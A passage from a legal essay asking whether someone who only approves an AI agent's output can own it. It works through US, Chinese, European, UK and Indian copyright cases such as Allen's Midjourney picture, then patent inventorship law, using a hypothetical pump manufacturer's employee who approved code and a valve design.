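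### Jason Allen and his 624 prompts

The Office's view now faces a test in court. In 2022 Jason Allen won first place in the Colorado State Fair's digital art competition with *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, a picture he had made with the image generator Midjourney. He applied to register it that September, named himself as the only author and did not mention AI. The Office learned about the use of AI from national news coverage and asked him how he had made the picture.

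Allen would not disclose his prompts, but he said they covered things like subject, tone, colours, composition and period style. According to the U.S. Copyright Office, he entered prompts at least 624 times, and each time Midjourney returned four images. He then chose one, used a feature that produced four variations on it, and selected the variation he found acceptable. Finally, he retouched it in Photoshop and used software to increase its resolution.

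The examiner agreed that Allen had added "new creative authorship" to the Midjourney image and offered to register his additions if he disclaimed the rest. A disclaimer is a short note on the application identifying what the claim leaves out. Someone who publishes an old novel with new illustrations, for instance, has to disclaim the novel. Allen refused because he wanted copyright in the whole picture. According to a timeline by the law firm McBrayer, the Office rejected his application in December 2022 and denied two requests to reconsider in 2023. He sued in September 2024.

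The case is therefore about whether Allen had to disclaim the Midjourney image, which is a narrower question than whether AI art can have a copyright. The Office says Allen could probably have registered his picture if he had accepted the disclaimer, and that it has registered hundreds of other works containing AI-generated material. But the judge can hardly decide whether the disclaimer was required without deciding whether Allen was the image's author.

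In its January 2026 brief, the Office argues that he was not the author, because his prompts supplied ideas and Midjourney turned them into a picture. It relies partly on Midjourney's own instructions to users. In them, the company recommended short, simple prompts and warned that the system would randomise anything the user left out, and that asking for a party with "no cake" would probably produce a cake. The Office also cites examples from its files. A request for a happy white bunny with low ears produced several bunnies with high ears, one with an ear missing and at least one that looked unhappy. The prompt "celadon owl pitcher" produced twelve quite different pitchers.

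None of these examples shows what effect Allen's own prompts had. A three-word request for a pitcher specifies almost nothing, and his prompts may have been much more detailed. But he has little basis for objecting to the comparison, because he kept his prompts secret. The Office also points out that he never claimed to have specified details such as the number of people in the picture, their dresses or the placement of the lights.

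The Office's brief quotes *Meshwerks* for the rule that courts look only at the final product and not at the process, even though the Office objects only to how Allen made the picture. If he had painted the same scene by hand, he would have owned the copyright. These positions seem compatible because *Meshwerks* concerned whether a work was original enough, and the Office doesn't dispute that Allen's picture is creative. The question here is who created it, which can't be answered without looking at the process.

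### The footnote about newer tools

In a footnote, the Office describes something close to an approve-only deployment. It says nothing in the record showed that Allen's first 623 prompts had influenced how Midjourney handled the 624th. At each stage he could only accept the whole image or reject it and try again.

This slightly understates what he could do. The Office itself said that the variations feature produced new images in the overall style and composition of the one he had picked. At least one of his choices therefore shaped the later images, but he couldn't keep the sky and change the figures.

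In the same footnote, the Office says that the case does not concern newer AI models, released from early 2025, which let people edit an image step by step in plain English. The Office doesn't say that users of those models are authors, but setting the models aside suggests that it sees a possible difference between choosing among finished results and working on one result. Even if the Office wins completely against Allen, the ruling might therefore do little to settle who is the author of an image that someone edited through a series of instructions, such as to move a lamp or darken the window and leave everything else alone.

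The difference also matters for coding agents. A programmer who sends code back with detailed corrections is working more like a user of the newer image models, while an employee who can only approve or reject an agent's actions has less control than Allen had in 2022.

### Adopting someone else's expression

Allen also argues that he adopted the image as his own, and the brief answers this at length. He relies mainly on *Alfred Bell v. Catalda Fine Arts* (1951), a case about engravings of old paintings. The court remarked that a copyist's bad eyesight, or a shock from a clap of thunder, might produce an unintended variation, and that the copyist could then "adopt it as his and copyright it".

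The U.S. Copyright Office replies first that the remark was not necessary to the decision, so it doesn't bind later courts. Its second, more persuasive reply is that the engraver in the example made the mark with their own hand, even though thunder startled them. The case may show that authors can own the results of their own accidents, but it doesn't show that they can own what someone or something else produced.

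The Office adds that randomness does not by itself prevent copyright. It matters as evidence, because if one prompt can produce pictures with different subjects, compositions and lighting, the person who wrote the prompt can't have determined those things. The Office compares Allen to the builder in *M.G.B. Homes*, who approved another person's drawings, and to the artist in *Kelley v. Chicago Park District* (2011), who planted a wildflower garden and could not claim a copyright in what grew there. It concludes that an author must "conceive and execute" the expression, and that supplying ideas, delegating the work and approving the result "is not enough".

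Taken literally, "execute" is too strict. The man in *Andrien* didn't print his own map, and the Office agrees elsewhere in the brief that an author need not physically create the work. The word must mean that the author either carries out the expression or directs someone else so closely that they have nothing creative left to do. Approval would not be enough on either reading. The builder saw the finished drawings and could have rejected them, but still was not their author.

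The parties have finished their written arguments. The case was still open when Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026) appeared on 7 July. McBrayer expected a ruling by the end of September 2026, but Judge William J. Martínez does not seem to have ruled by early December.

The judge may not have to accept the Copyright Office's view of the law. Since a 2024 Supreme Court decision, federal judges have had to interpret statutes for themselves instead of deferring to an agency's reading. The Office accepts this but asks the judge to defer to its factual findings, including how much control Midjourney gave its users. If the judge rules for the Office mainly on that ground, the decision will apply most clearly to people who used similar tools in a similar way.

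### The 400 lines of code

The employee's claim to the code is much weaker than Allen's claim to his picture. Allen thought of the scene, wrote the prompts, and saw four images at a time, and he could change his instructions when he disliked them all. He also retouched the picture, and the Office was willing to register that part. The employee may not even know what the agent was told to do, sees only one version of the code, and can't request another or edit the code.

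*S.O.S.* supports the same conclusion. The woman in that case was not an author even though she told the programmers what the software should do, and the employee told the agent nothing. Even a brilliant programmer who read and fully understood all 400 lines would not become their author by approving them. Careful reading might make the approval a better safety check, but the employee would still have determined none of the expression.

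Better AI probably won't make someone the author of a work they only approve. The Copyright Office might one day accept that prompts give enough control, but that would benefit whoever wrote the prompts. An approver who isn't allowed to instruct the agent gains no control when it follows instructions more closely.

Somebody else at the company could have a claim to part of the code. If the agent moved 150 of the 400 lines from a file that a colleague wrote in 2019, those lines are still human work. If a senior programmer had written out the logic step by step, named every function and fixed the order, and the agent had only put this into a programming language, the agent's part might be close enough to transcription for the programmer to be the author under *Andrien*. Merely asking for code to stop the pump overheating would not be enough.

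The same reasoning applies to the structural drawing that the employee approved that day. It resembles the floor plan in *M.G.B. Homes*, except that the employee did not supply a sketch.

### If nobody is the author

If no human determined the expression in the 400 lines, no one owns copyright in them, and the manufacturer's position as an employer doesn't change that. US law treats an employer as the author of what its employees create in their jobs (work made for hire), and Thaler argued that the Creativity Machine was his employee. The court held that a human must still create the work, and a lower court had noted that the machine had no copyright to transfer. The pump manufacturer's employee is human, but has created nothing that the company could be treated as the author of.

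The rest of the program keeps whatever protection it had. If human programmers wrote the other 50,000 lines, a rival who copies the whole program will infringe the copyright in those lines, but one who takes only the 400 lines probably won't. The manufacturer could still keep the code secret and sue anyone who steals it, since trade secret law doesn't require an author, but that is little help once the code is public. It could also make customers promise not to copy the code, but the contract wouldn't bind anyone else.

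When registering its software, the company would also have to follow the Office's rule that applicants disclaim AI-generated material if there is more than a trivial amount of it. A line or two on the form is enough, but leaving it out can put the registration at risk. The brief cites *Oliver v. Meow Wolf* (2023), in which a court invalidated a registration because the claimant had knowingly failed to exclude material that another person had created.

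Courts normally presume that a copyright with a registration certificate is valid unless the other side proves otherwise. A rival's lawyers would ask for the approval logs, the same kind of record that helps a supplier prove the purchase order. If the logs show that the agent proposed 400 lines and that the employee accepted them unchanged 30 seconds later, they would be good evidence that the employee wrote none of them, and could help the rival defeat the copyright.

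Thaler complained that rules like this discourage people from making things with AI. Millett answered that machines don't respond to economic incentives, and that people can still get copyright in work they make with AI's help. The loss may not matter much to the pump manufacturer, because it sells pumps and would need the software anyway. A company that sells only software, and whose staff mostly approve what agents write, has more reason to worry. Congress would have to change the law to help such a company, and the Copyright Office has advised against changing it.

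## The view that choosing and rejecting can be authorship

Some copyright lawyers think the Copyright Office defines authorship too narrowly. A street photographer doesn't make the street, the crowd or the weather. She may take 600 pictures in an afternoon and keep one, and she is still its author. If she can be an author partly by choosing well among things she didn't make, they argue, so can someone who works with an AI system. Because an approver only chooses, this is the best argument for anyone who wants copyright in work that a person only approved.

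### Photographs and accidents

Jason Allen compares himself to a photographer in his August 2025 motion, which asks the judge to rule for him without a trial. According to IPWatchdog's *AI Artist Challenges Copyright Office Denial of AI-Assisted Work*, he argues that writing more than 600 prompts in pursuit of one mental picture easily meets the low standard of creativity in *Feist*. He also argues that his choice of tool can't count against him, because the Copyright Act doesn't restrict the tools an author may use.

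*Filling the Gap Left by Thaler* (2025), a lawyers' article about the motion, quotes Allen's argument that courts have never denied photographers copyright for lacking "sufficient control" over their results. He also says that "luck-based creation" has long been protected, and that the Office is trying to take this protection away from some people who use AI.

American courts have protected pictures captured by luck. Abraham Zapruder went to film President Kennedy's motorcade in Dallas in 1963 and filmed the assassination. He had no control over what happened in front of him, but in *Time v. Bernard Geis* (1968) a court held that his film could be copyrighted. The court relied on his choices, including the kind of camera, the lens and the spot where he stood.

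The U.S. Copyright Office responds to Allen with a case he cited, *Harney v. Sony* (2013). A photographer photographed a man carrying his daughter piggyback near a church, and Sony restaged the picture for a television film. The court held that the photographer's copyright didn't cover the pose, the clothes or the church. So even if the judge treated Allen like a photographer, Allen would own only what he contributed, which may be less than the whole picture he claims.

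Allen says he contributed a good deal. According to his court papers, he asked for women in Victorian dresses performing opera, a space helmet for each performer, an audience, and a window onto the outside world. This seems more specific than the general description he gave the Office. The difference could hurt him, because a judge reviewing an agency's decision normally considers only the material the agency had when it decided.

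In a footnote, Allen concedes that picking one shell on a beach may not make it yours. An approver who accepts a single finished proposal is in much the same position. But someone who gathers 200 shells and arranges them in the shape of a ship has made something, even though they didn't make the shells.

### Selection and arrangement

Copyright law calls this kind of authorship "selection and arrangement." The author chooses and orders elements, and copyright protects the choice and order but not the elements themselves. *Copyright Developments in the Law*, an article in the *Harvard Law Review*, gives the example of curating an anthology of existing short stories. The curator doesn't own the stories, and anyone with permission from a story's author can reprint it elsewhere. But a rival can't publish the same stories in the same order.

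*Feist* concerned a compilation. Rural, a telephone company in Kansas, refused to license its listings, and Feist copied about 1,300 of them into a larger directory. The Supreme Court accepted that a collection of facts can have a copyright, but called that copyright "thin", because others may take the facts as long as they don't copy the selection and arrangement. Rural's selection and arrangement weren't original, because it had listed every subscriber alphabetically.

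Later that year, an appeals court held that a directory did qualify for copyright. In *Key Publications v. Chinatown Today* (1991), the editor of a business directory for New York's Chinese-American community had left out businesses that she didn't expect to stay open for long, and the court found this judgement creative enough. She had in effect accepted or rejected each business, so her case is more useful to an approver than the photography cases are. Her company still lost, because the rival directory had repeated many of her listings without copying her overall selection or arrangement.

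### From *Zarya of the Dawn* to *American Cheese*

The Copyright Office applied these rules to the AI images in *Zarya of the Dawn*, a comic book by Kris Kashtanova. Kashtanova wrote the text and made the pictures with Midjourney, using "hundreds or thousands of descriptive prompts". In 2023 the Office replaced the original registration with a narrower one that covered the text and the selection and arrangement of pictures and text on each page, but not the pictures themselves. Copying the whole comic would therefore infringe Kashtanova's copyright, but printing one of the pictures on a T-shirt probably would not.

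The Office registered *A Single Piece of American Cheese* in January 2025. Unlike *Zarya*, which had many pictures to arrange, it is a single image made entirely of AI-generated material. Kent Keirsey, the head of the image-software company Invoke, started with a generated picture and changed it by inpainting, which means marking an area and having the system generate something new there. His company says he made roughly 35 such edits. The Office at first refused to register the image but changed its mind after Keirsey showed how he had built it up. The registration covers his selection, coordination and arrangement of the AI-generated material.

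The Office has not said how many edits are enough. The number of choices was probably higher than the 35 edits, because a user can generate several versions of an area before keeping one. A court could still disagree with the registration.

Edward Lee, a law professor at Santa Clara University, thinks the registration of works like this undermines the Office's case against Allen. In *Jason Allen hires Ryan Abbott in case v. Copyright Office* (2025), a post on his blog, Chat GPT Is Eating the World, he calls the difference between inpainting and repeated prompting "a distinction without a difference". A user can select and arrange the elements of a picture with either method.

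A reader who replied to the post imagined a user who wants to replace a seagull in the top right corner of a beach scene with a sandpiper. If the user marks the seagull and asks for a sandpiper, the user decides where the new bird goes, but rewriting the prompt may also add a sunset, calmer waves and a woman in a beach chair. The reader's point seems right for the version of Midjourney that Allen used. As the reader acknowledged, it is much weaker for a system that can follow the instruction "replace the seagull" and leave everything else alone.

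Lee also filed an amicus brief (one from someone who isn't a party to the case) supporting Allen in September 2025. *Filling the Gap Left by Thaler* summarises the brief's argument that the refusal conflicts with the Copyright Act and Supreme Court precedent, and that the Office ignored copyright's history of accommodating new technologies and new ways for people to create. Lee complains on his blog that the Office asks whether a human supplied the "traditional elements of authorship", a phrase he says no federal court has ever used. The Office traces the phrase to a 1965 report by its then head and says that it only restates the older cases.

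The 1965 report includes selection and arrangement among those elements. Lee and the Office therefore agree that people can be authors by selecting and arranging, but they disagree about whether a person who keeps rewriting a prompt is the one who selects and arranges.

### Lee's argument about software

In *Vibe Coding Authorship* (2026), Lee applies the same idea to vibe coding, in which a person describes a program in ordinary language and an AI system writes the code. He argues that this person can be an author by making an original selection and arrangement of the program's modules (parts that do separate jobs) or of what appears on its screens.

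Several practising lawyers hold similar views. *Vibe Coding Adds More Cracks to Software's Thin Copyright Shield* (Jahner, 2026) quotes Avery Williams, who expects that decisions about how to build AI-made code into a larger program could earn copyright protection. Marsha Gentner compares the programmer to a photographer whose camera "does the actual work". Susan Goldsmith, who is more doubtful, says it is unsettled whether directing an AI system to write code can be authorship, but that "so far the answer seems to be no".

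Lee concedes that this protection would be thin and would stop only near-identical copies. It could still be valuable when code leaks. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally posted about 500,000 lines of its internal code online, and sent copyright notices to have the copies removed. A thin copyright covers leaked code that someone reposts unchanged, but probably not a competitor's version that takes a few useful modules and rearranges the rest.

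Some programs might get even less copyright protection. In *Computer Associates v. Altai* (1992), an appeals court held that copyright doesn't protect parts of a program's structure that are necessary for efficiency. If the pump software reads the temperature, compares it with a limit and then slows the motor, nobody can own that sequence, because the software could hardly work in any other order.

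In *Will Anthropic's Boris Cherny be the one most responsible for killing copyrights*, Lee therefore suggests that Congress consider a separate, limited right for AI-written programs, lasting three years if the program is registered and one year if it isn't. Boris Cherny, who runs Claude Code, has said that he hadn't written a line of code by hand in eight months and now sets up loops in which the system works out what to write next. Lee thinks the limited right could take over as copyright disappears.

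One of Lee's aims is to give companies a reason to employ human creators instead of automating everything. His two proposals conflict on this point, because a right that also covers fully automated programs would reward companies that employ nobody to design them. The reward would be small, however. The right would last three years, which is a long time for some software, but copyright in an employee's work can last 95 years from publication.

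### When two buttons are enough

*Key Publications* suggests that someone who can only approve or reject can sometimes be an author. Suppose the pump manufacturer wants a calendar, and its agent proposes 300 AI-generated pictures one at a time. The employee approves 12 of them because together they follow water from a mountain spring to a kitchen tap. That selection is creative, so the manufacturer, as the employer, could own a thin copyright in the set of 12. It wouldn't own the individual pictures, or their order if the software sorted them by date.

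The five proposals in the employee's working day don't form a single work. The employee also approved all of them, so they selected nothing, just as Rural selected nothing when it listed every subscriber. They couldn't select within the code either, because they had to accept or reject the 400 lines as a whole.

An approver who reviews a program piece by piece has a better claim to authorship. An employee who says yes or no to each of 20 optional modules is choosing among 2²⁰ possible programs, just over a million. But the number of options doesn't make the choice creative. If the employee keeps the modules that pass a test and rejects the ones that fail, any competent colleague would end up with the same program. In *BellSouth v. Donnelley* (1993), an appeals court held that a directory publisher's decisions about which area to cover and when to stop taking new listings were not creative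 selection. Approving modules because they work looks similar to those decisions.

The employee would have a stronger claim to authorship if all 20 modules worked and they chose among them by taste, for example by keeping the six screens that make the pump's controls feel like an old ship's engine room. Even then, the agent would have decided how the screens fit together, so the employee would have a claim to the selection but not the arrangement.

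Copyright law doesn't require the approver to have been careful. A photographer who presses the shutter on instinct can be the photo's author, and an approver who spent two seconds choosing each calendar picture might still have made a creative selection.

### Rejecting with reasons

A rejection can also change what the agent does next. Suppose the agent proposes a warning screen for the pump, and the employee presses Reject until a better one appears. The agent learns from each rejection that something was wrong but not what to change, so it still decides the wording, colours and layout of the next version. On the Copyright Office's view, the employee gets another version to choose from but no more control over what it contains.

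A message attached to the rejection could change that, but one that said only "Too alarming" would add little, because it leaves the expression to the agent. A message that tells the agent to put the temperature above the pressure, remove the red border and use four sentences supplied by the employee is much closer to authorship, because the employee has written those sentences and decided where two parts of the screen go. After 30 such messages, the employee's position would resemble Keirsey's, provided the agent changed only what the employee asked it to.

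It doesn't seem to matter legally whether the employee gives those instructions in a prompt, an edit or a rejection message. The copyright would come from what the employee wrote, and a strictly approve-only deployment doesn't let the employee write anything.

### How an approver would fare abroad

Chinese courts have recognized authorship of AI-generated images more readily than the U.S. Copyright Office. In *Li v. Liu* (2023), Li had made a picture of a young woman with the image generator Stable Diffusion, and Liu, a blogger, used it without permission to illustrate a poem. The Beijing Internet Court held that Li was the author because he had designed the figure, chosen and ordered the prompts, adjusted the settings and selected the final picture. It ordered Liu to pay 500 yuan. A court in Changshu later protected a picture of a heart-shaped structure above a river, which its author had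 made with Midjourney and edited in Photoshop. Thaler's *Reply Brief* (2026) to the U.S. Supreme Court cites a report of a second Chinese ruling in favor of protecting AI images, dated March 2025.

Other Chinese rulings reported in 2025 were stricter. A court in Zhangjiagang refused to protect AI pictures of butterfly-shaped chairs because the claimant hadn't shown enough creative control over them, and the Beijing Internet Court rejected a claim by someone who couldn't document how they had made an image. An approver who wrote no prompts and changed no settings could rely only on having selected a result, the last thing the court counted in *Li v. Liu*, and that is unlikely to be enough by itself. An employee who sets up the agent's task and also approves the outcome would have a better chance in China than in the United States.

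In the European Union, a work must reflect its author's "free and creative choices". The EU's Court of Justice explained in *Painer* (2011) that a portrait photographer can make such choices before, during and after taking the picture, such as the lighting, the framing and the developing technique. In *Football Dataco* (2012), a case about football fixture lists, the court held that effort and skill don't make a database original if technical rules leave no room for creative freedom.

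The manufacturer could therefore have an argument for authorship of its calendar in Europe, but not of code that the employee approved because it passed the tests. A Czech court also took a narrow view of prompts. In 2023 it rejected a claim to an AI picture of two people signing a contract, partly because the claimant hadn't proved that he was its author, and suggested that his prompt was only an idea.

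When a computer-generated work has no human author, the UK's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 treats the person who made the "arrangements necessary" for the work as its author and protects the work for 50 years. In *Nova Productions v. Mazooma* (2006), which concerned an arcade pool game, the High Court held that the person who designed and programmed the game had made those arrangements. It also held that the player was not an author of the on-screen images, even though the player's actions affected which ones appeared.

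An approver looks more like the player than the programmer. The pump manufacturer might still get the copyright because it chose the agent, paid for it and set it to work, but it would have the same claim if nobody had approved the code. The manufacturer shouldn't rely too heavily on the rule, because in December 2024 the UK government consulted on abolishing it and favoured doing so unless people could show that it was useful. Parliament does not appear to have repealed it so far.

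India has a similar rule, which its Copyright Office applied to Thaler's picture on 31 August 2026. Section 2(d)(vi) of the Indian Copyright Act, as quoted in the Indian Copyright Office's *Copyright Office Order* (2026), defines the author of a computer-generated work as "the person who causes the ...". According to Thyagarajan's *AI and Copyright*, the registrar, Unnat Pandit, found that a work made by a computational process can be original. Pandit also found that Thaler, not his AI system, had caused the picture to be created.

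Thaler still lost because he insisted on naming the system as the author even after the Office offered him the chance to change the application, according to Intepat's *DABUS Denied Copyright Authorship in India* (2026). Ryan Abbott, who has represented both Thaler and Allen, nevertheless welcomed the ruling. In *Indian Copyright Office makes landmark decision on AI-generated works* (2026), he points out that Indian law, unlike US law, expressly recognises computer-generated works.

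BananaIP, an Indian law firm, explains that Thaler had designed and configured the system, given it his own photographs, and written descriptions linking them to words. Thaler said he had used no text prompt and hadn't intervened while the system made the picture. The registrar therefore credited work done before the system started, and limited the ruling to the facts of Thaler's application. Patel (2026), in *India's DABUS copyright test may not work for everyday AI users*, considers the outcome less certain for people who only prompt, select or edit.

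An approver would have trouble meeting even the plain meaning of "causes". By the time the pump manufacturer's employee sees the 400 lines, the agent has written them and the software has saved them. If the employee presses Reject, the lines stay out of the pump but still exist. An employee who approves the code causes the company to use it, but the person who gave the agent the task has a much better claim to have caused its creation.

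## Patent law: conceiving an invention and recognising one

The valve design may be the most valuable thing the pump manufacturer's employee approved that day. Copyright doesn't protect how a useful object works, so a competitor could buy a pump, take the valve apart and copy it. A patent would let the manufacturer stop others from making, using or selling the valve for about 20 years, even if they had thought of it independently. But a US patent has to name the people who invented the valve, and the employee is the only person named in the log.

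### A moment in the mind

US courts decide who invented something by asking who conceived it. The Federal Circuit, the appeals court for US patent cases, defines conception as forming in the mind a "definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention". The idea must be clear enough that someone with ordinary skill in the field could build the invention without extensive research. Someone who thinks of "a valve that doesn't leak at high pressure" has only a goal. To conceive the invention, they must also know, for example, what shape of disc to press against what kind of seat, and how to hold it there.

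The Federal Circuit's *Burroughs Wellcome Co. v. Barr Laboratories, Inc.* (1994) concerned AZT, a drug for HIV. In late 1984, scientists at Burroughs Wellcome found that AZT worked against two mouse viruses. By 6 February 1985, the company had drafted a patent application for treating HIV patients with AZT. It also sent a sample, labelled only "Compound S", to government researchers who could test it on the live human virus. On 20 February, the researchers reported that AZT worked against it.

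Two makers of generic drugs later argued that the government researchers were inventors too, because the company had only hoped the drug would work until those researchers tested it. The court disagreed on five of the six patents. The company's scientists had already settled on the compound, the disease and the dose, and an inventor doesn't have to know that an invention will work. Finding that out is part of "reduction to practice", the later step of making or testing the invention. The court sent the sixth patent, which covered raising patients' T-cell counts, back for further proceedings.

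An inventor doesn't need to control the work that follows the idea. A woman who thinks of a new valve and describes it fully to a machinist has invented it, even if she never visits the workshop. A patent protects the solution, so the inventor is the person who thought of it. Under copyright's test of creative control, authorship of a drawing of the valve would instead depend on who determined the drawing's details. The date of the idea also mattered a great deal for patent applications filed before March 2013, because the United States generally gave the patent to the first person to invent.

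Conception happens in the inventor's mind, so courts want corroborating evidence, such as a dated notebook or the draft application in the AZT case. Such evidence can help some approvers, because a person who can only approve or reject an agent's proposals may still have had the same idea independently. If the employee had sketched the same valve in March and shown it to a colleague, and the agent independently proposed it in June, the employee could be its inventor even if they rejected the agent's proposal.

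### *Thaler v. Vidal* and the 2024 guidance

Stephen Thaler, who lost the copyright case over his Creativity Machine, also filed two patent applications naming his AI system DABUS as the sole inventor. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), the Federal Circuit held that an inventor must be a human being because the Patent Act defines an inventor as an "individual". Thaler maintained that he hadn't contributed to the conception of either invention, according to JD Supra, which publishes articles by lawyers. The court therefore had no human claimant to consider, and it expressly left open whether people can patent inventions they make with AI's help.

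The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) took up that question in February 2024, in the USPTO's *Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2024). It borrowed a test for joint inventors from *Pannu v. Iolab* (1998). Under the *Pannu* factors, each joint inventor must:

1. contribute significantly to the conception of the invention or its reduction to practice;
2. make a contribution that is "not insignificant in quality" when measured against the whole invention;
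3. do more than explain well-known ideas or the current state of the field to the real inventors.

The USPTO applied these factors even to one person working alone with an AI system. It said that someone who "merely recognizes and appreciates" the system's output as an invention is "not necessarily an inventor", particularly if any skilled person could see what the output was good for. Owning the system, overseeing it or giving it a problem to solve wasn't enough either, though a person might qualify by writing a prompt designed to draw out a particular solution. If no human had contributed significantly to a claim (a numbered statement of what the patent covers), the applicant had to cancel or amend it.

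The USPTO relied partly on *Solvay v. Honeywell* (2010). Honeywell's engineers had repeated a process that Russian scientists had already worked out, and the court held that understanding and reproducing it didn't make the engineers its inventors.

The facts of *In re VerHoef* (2018) are closer to an approval step. Jeff VerHoef was building a harness to help his dog walk, and a veterinarian suggested a figure-eight loop around the dog's toes. VerHoef used the suggestion and applied for a patent alone, arguing that he had kept "intellectual domination" over the project. Although he had done far more than approve the loop, the court held that he couldn't be the sole inventor because the loop was the veterinarian's idea.

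### What the Patent Office changed in 2025

In November 2025, under a new director, the USPTO withdrew all of this and published its *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025). The *Pannu* factors now apply only among humans. When one person works with AI, the question is whether that person conceived the invention. The USPTO compares AI systems to laboratory equipment and says they "may provide services and generate ideas" but remain tools.

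The new text drops the warnings about people who only recognise an output or oversee the system, and has no worked examples like those the agency published in 2024. A similar warning remains for plant patents. A grower must have helped to create a new plant, and can't patent one merely by noticing that it is unusual and propagating it.

Rich and Borella (2025), on the blog Patent Docs, compare the change to a "point of emphasis" in sport, where the rules stay the same but the referees watch for different things. Both versions rest on the same court decisions, and *Solvay* is still good law, so the missing sentence does little to help an approver.

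Read literally, the new test could be harder to pass than the 2024 one. Under the 2024 test, a person who supplied half of a solution could qualify, because half is a significant contribution. Now the lone human must have "possessed knowledge of all the limitations of the claimed invention", which means every feature listed in the claim. The USPTO doesn't say whether the person must have thought of those features or could have learned them from the machine. If VerHoef had got the loop from a chatbot, he would have known every feature by the time he applied but thought of only some of them. I suspect the USPTO would now give him the patent, but a court could disagree, since the agency's guidance isn't law.

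The 2025 guidance still seems to be in force, and Intepat's *USPTO AI-Assisted Inventorship Guidance vs India’s DABUS Position* treated it as current in August 2026. No US court appears to have ruled on a case in which a person approved an AI system's finished invention. PYMNTS's *Patent Offices Race to Define Who Owns Agentic AI Inventions* reported in June 2026 that no jurisdiction had fully resolved who owns what agents produce.

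### The best case for the approver

Inventors may use other people's help. In *O'Reilly v. Morse* (1853), the Supreme Court held that Samuel Morse was still the inventor of his telegraph even though he had taken advice from experts. If an AI agent is a tool that generates ideas, someone could argue that its ideas belong to nobody until a person understands them.

Courts have also held that a person who makes something new by accident, without noticing it, hasn't conceived it. Conception requires someone to recognise the invention, and in law software can't conceive anything. On this argument, the employee is the first person to have the complete valve in mind, and conceives it when they study the drawing and see that it would work.

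Some cases about unpredictable fields seem to help people who claim inventorship after testing an AI system's output. In *Amgen v. Chugai* (1991), which concerned the gene for a human protein, the court found no conception until the scientists had isolated the gene, because until then they didn't know its structure. Under the 2024 guidance, a person who runs a successful experiment on an AI system's output might sometimes be an inventor. The guidance cited *Dana-Farber v. Ono* (2020), in which a scientist became a joint inventor of a cancer treatment partly because he had found relevant sequences with an automated database search and then tested tumours himself.

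I don't think the argument works for someone who approves a finished design, because recognition may be necessary for conception without being sufficient. Anyone who reads a published patent carefully also gains a complete idea of the invention, but that doesn't make the reader an inventor. Morse took information from experts and worked out the telegraph himself, whereas the agent gives the employee the complete valve design.

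The cases on unpredictable fields don't fill the gap. In the AZT case, the Federal Circuit explained that conception had failed in those cases because the idea was incomplete, not merely because the field was unpredictable. The court applied this reasoning to the gene-editing method CRISPR in May 2025, holding that the USPTO's appeal board had wrongly required scientists "to know their invention would work", according to White & Case's *Federal Circuit Clarifies Standard for Patent Conception in Ongoing CRISPR Dispute*. IPWatchdog's *PTAB Upholds Priority Win for Broad Institute in CRISPR Patent Case* (2026) reports that the scientists lost again in March, when the board reconsidered the case and found they hadn't proved conception before their rivals had made the method work.

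If conception doesn't require recognising that an invention works, it is hard to see why recognising this should be enough to count as conception. Genetic Engineering & Biotechnology News (2009) drew a similar lesson from *University of Pittsburgh v. Hedrick*, in which the court held that proving a colleague's idea works doesn't by itself make someone a co-inventor.

When courts in these cases decided that someone who had only tested or recognised an invention was not its inventor, another human had usually conceived it. If a court decides the same about the employee, there may be no inventor at all. The law firm Volpe Koenig argues that the only coherent course is to treat AI as a tool that human inventors use. That would prevent rivals from challenging a patent for not naming the AI as a co-inventor, but it wouldn't establish which human, if any, conceived the invention. For example, a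 manager who approves the purchase of a microscope doesn't thereby invent what a colleague develops with it.

### The valve

The employee saw a finished drawing for at most 30 seconds and pressed Approve. Valves are fairly predictable, so a competent engineer could probably tell from the drawing what this one was for. An expert who studied the drawing for a week before approving it would understand the valve much better, but still wouldn't have conceived it.

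The result would be different if the employee added an idea. For example, the agent might design the valve to stop water flowing backwards, and the employee might realise that mounting it the other way round would soften the surge when a pump shuts off. If nobody had thought of that before, the employee would have conceived a new use and could seek a patent on that use, though not on the valve itself. The employee would need some record of the idea, such as an email to a colleague, because the log can record only "accept".

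Whoever gave the agent the task may have a better claim to be the inventor. A design engineer who specified the disc, the seat and the spring, and left the agent to draw them, probably conceived the valve. An engineer who asked only for a valve that wouldn't leak had a goal but hadn't conceived a way to achieve it.

### Britain and Europe

The UK's Patents Act 1977 defines the inventor as the "actual deviser" of the invention. In *Yeda v. Rhone-Poulenc* (2007), the House of Lords took this to mean the person who came up with the inventive concept, as opposed to a pretended deviser. An employee who approved somebody else's concept would fail that test, and I see no reason why approving a machine's concept should be different.

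The UK Supreme Court rejected DABUS as an inventor in December 2023. Managing IP's *AI can’t invent, UK Supreme Court rules* quotes Lord Kitchin as saying that "only a person can devise an invention." The court added that the case might have ended differently if Thaler had claimed to be the inventor and called DABUS a highly sophisticated tool.

The European Patent Office also accepts only human inventors, as the patent firm Keltie notes. When its appeal board rejected DABUS, the board said it knew of no case law preventing the user or owner of a device from naming himself as inventor. The office doesn't check whether the named inventor is the right one. Germany's Federal Court of Justice went further in 2024 and let Thaler name himself as the inventor, with a note that he had prompted DABUS to generate the invention, whereas the pump manufacturer's employee did no prompting.

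### When the mistake comes out

American examiners don't usually check who made the invention either. The USPTO presumes that the people named on an application are the real inventors, and it said in 2024 that applicants rarely needed to submit information about inventorship. Each inventor signs a declaration that they believe they are an original inventor, and a deliberate lie can be a crime. An employee who honestly thinks that approving the valve counts as inventing it could sign, and the manufacturer could hold the patent for years before anyone questioned who invented the valve.

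A competitor sued for infringement has good reason to check whether the patent names the right inventors. Fortress Iron, which sells railings, sued a rival over two patents and learned during the case that it had left out two co-inventors who worked for a Chinese business partner. It added one but couldn't find the other. US law allows a court to correct such a mistake only after giving everyone concerned notice and a chance to be heard, so on 2 April 2026 the Federal Circuit held both patents invalid. In Fortress Iron's *Petition for Panel Rehearing and Rehearing En Banc* (2026), filed in May, the company said it had since found the missing co-inventor and asked the court to reconsider.

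If an agent conceived the valve, there would be no human inventor to find. Crowell & Moring's *Who Invented That?* (2026) warns that a patent without one apparently couldn't be saved, and advises companies accused of infringement to investigate how the patent's owner used AI.

UK law is more favourable to the manufacturer, because only someone with a right to the patent can have it revoked on the ground that it was granted to the wrong person. A competitor with no such right couldn't use that ground.

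In an American case, a challenger could use the agent's files and the approval log to invalidate the patent, just as a challenger could use the log to defeat a copyright in the code. The manufacturer couldn't then keep the design secret, because the patent would already have made it public.

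## The view that only a real review counts: data protection and AI law

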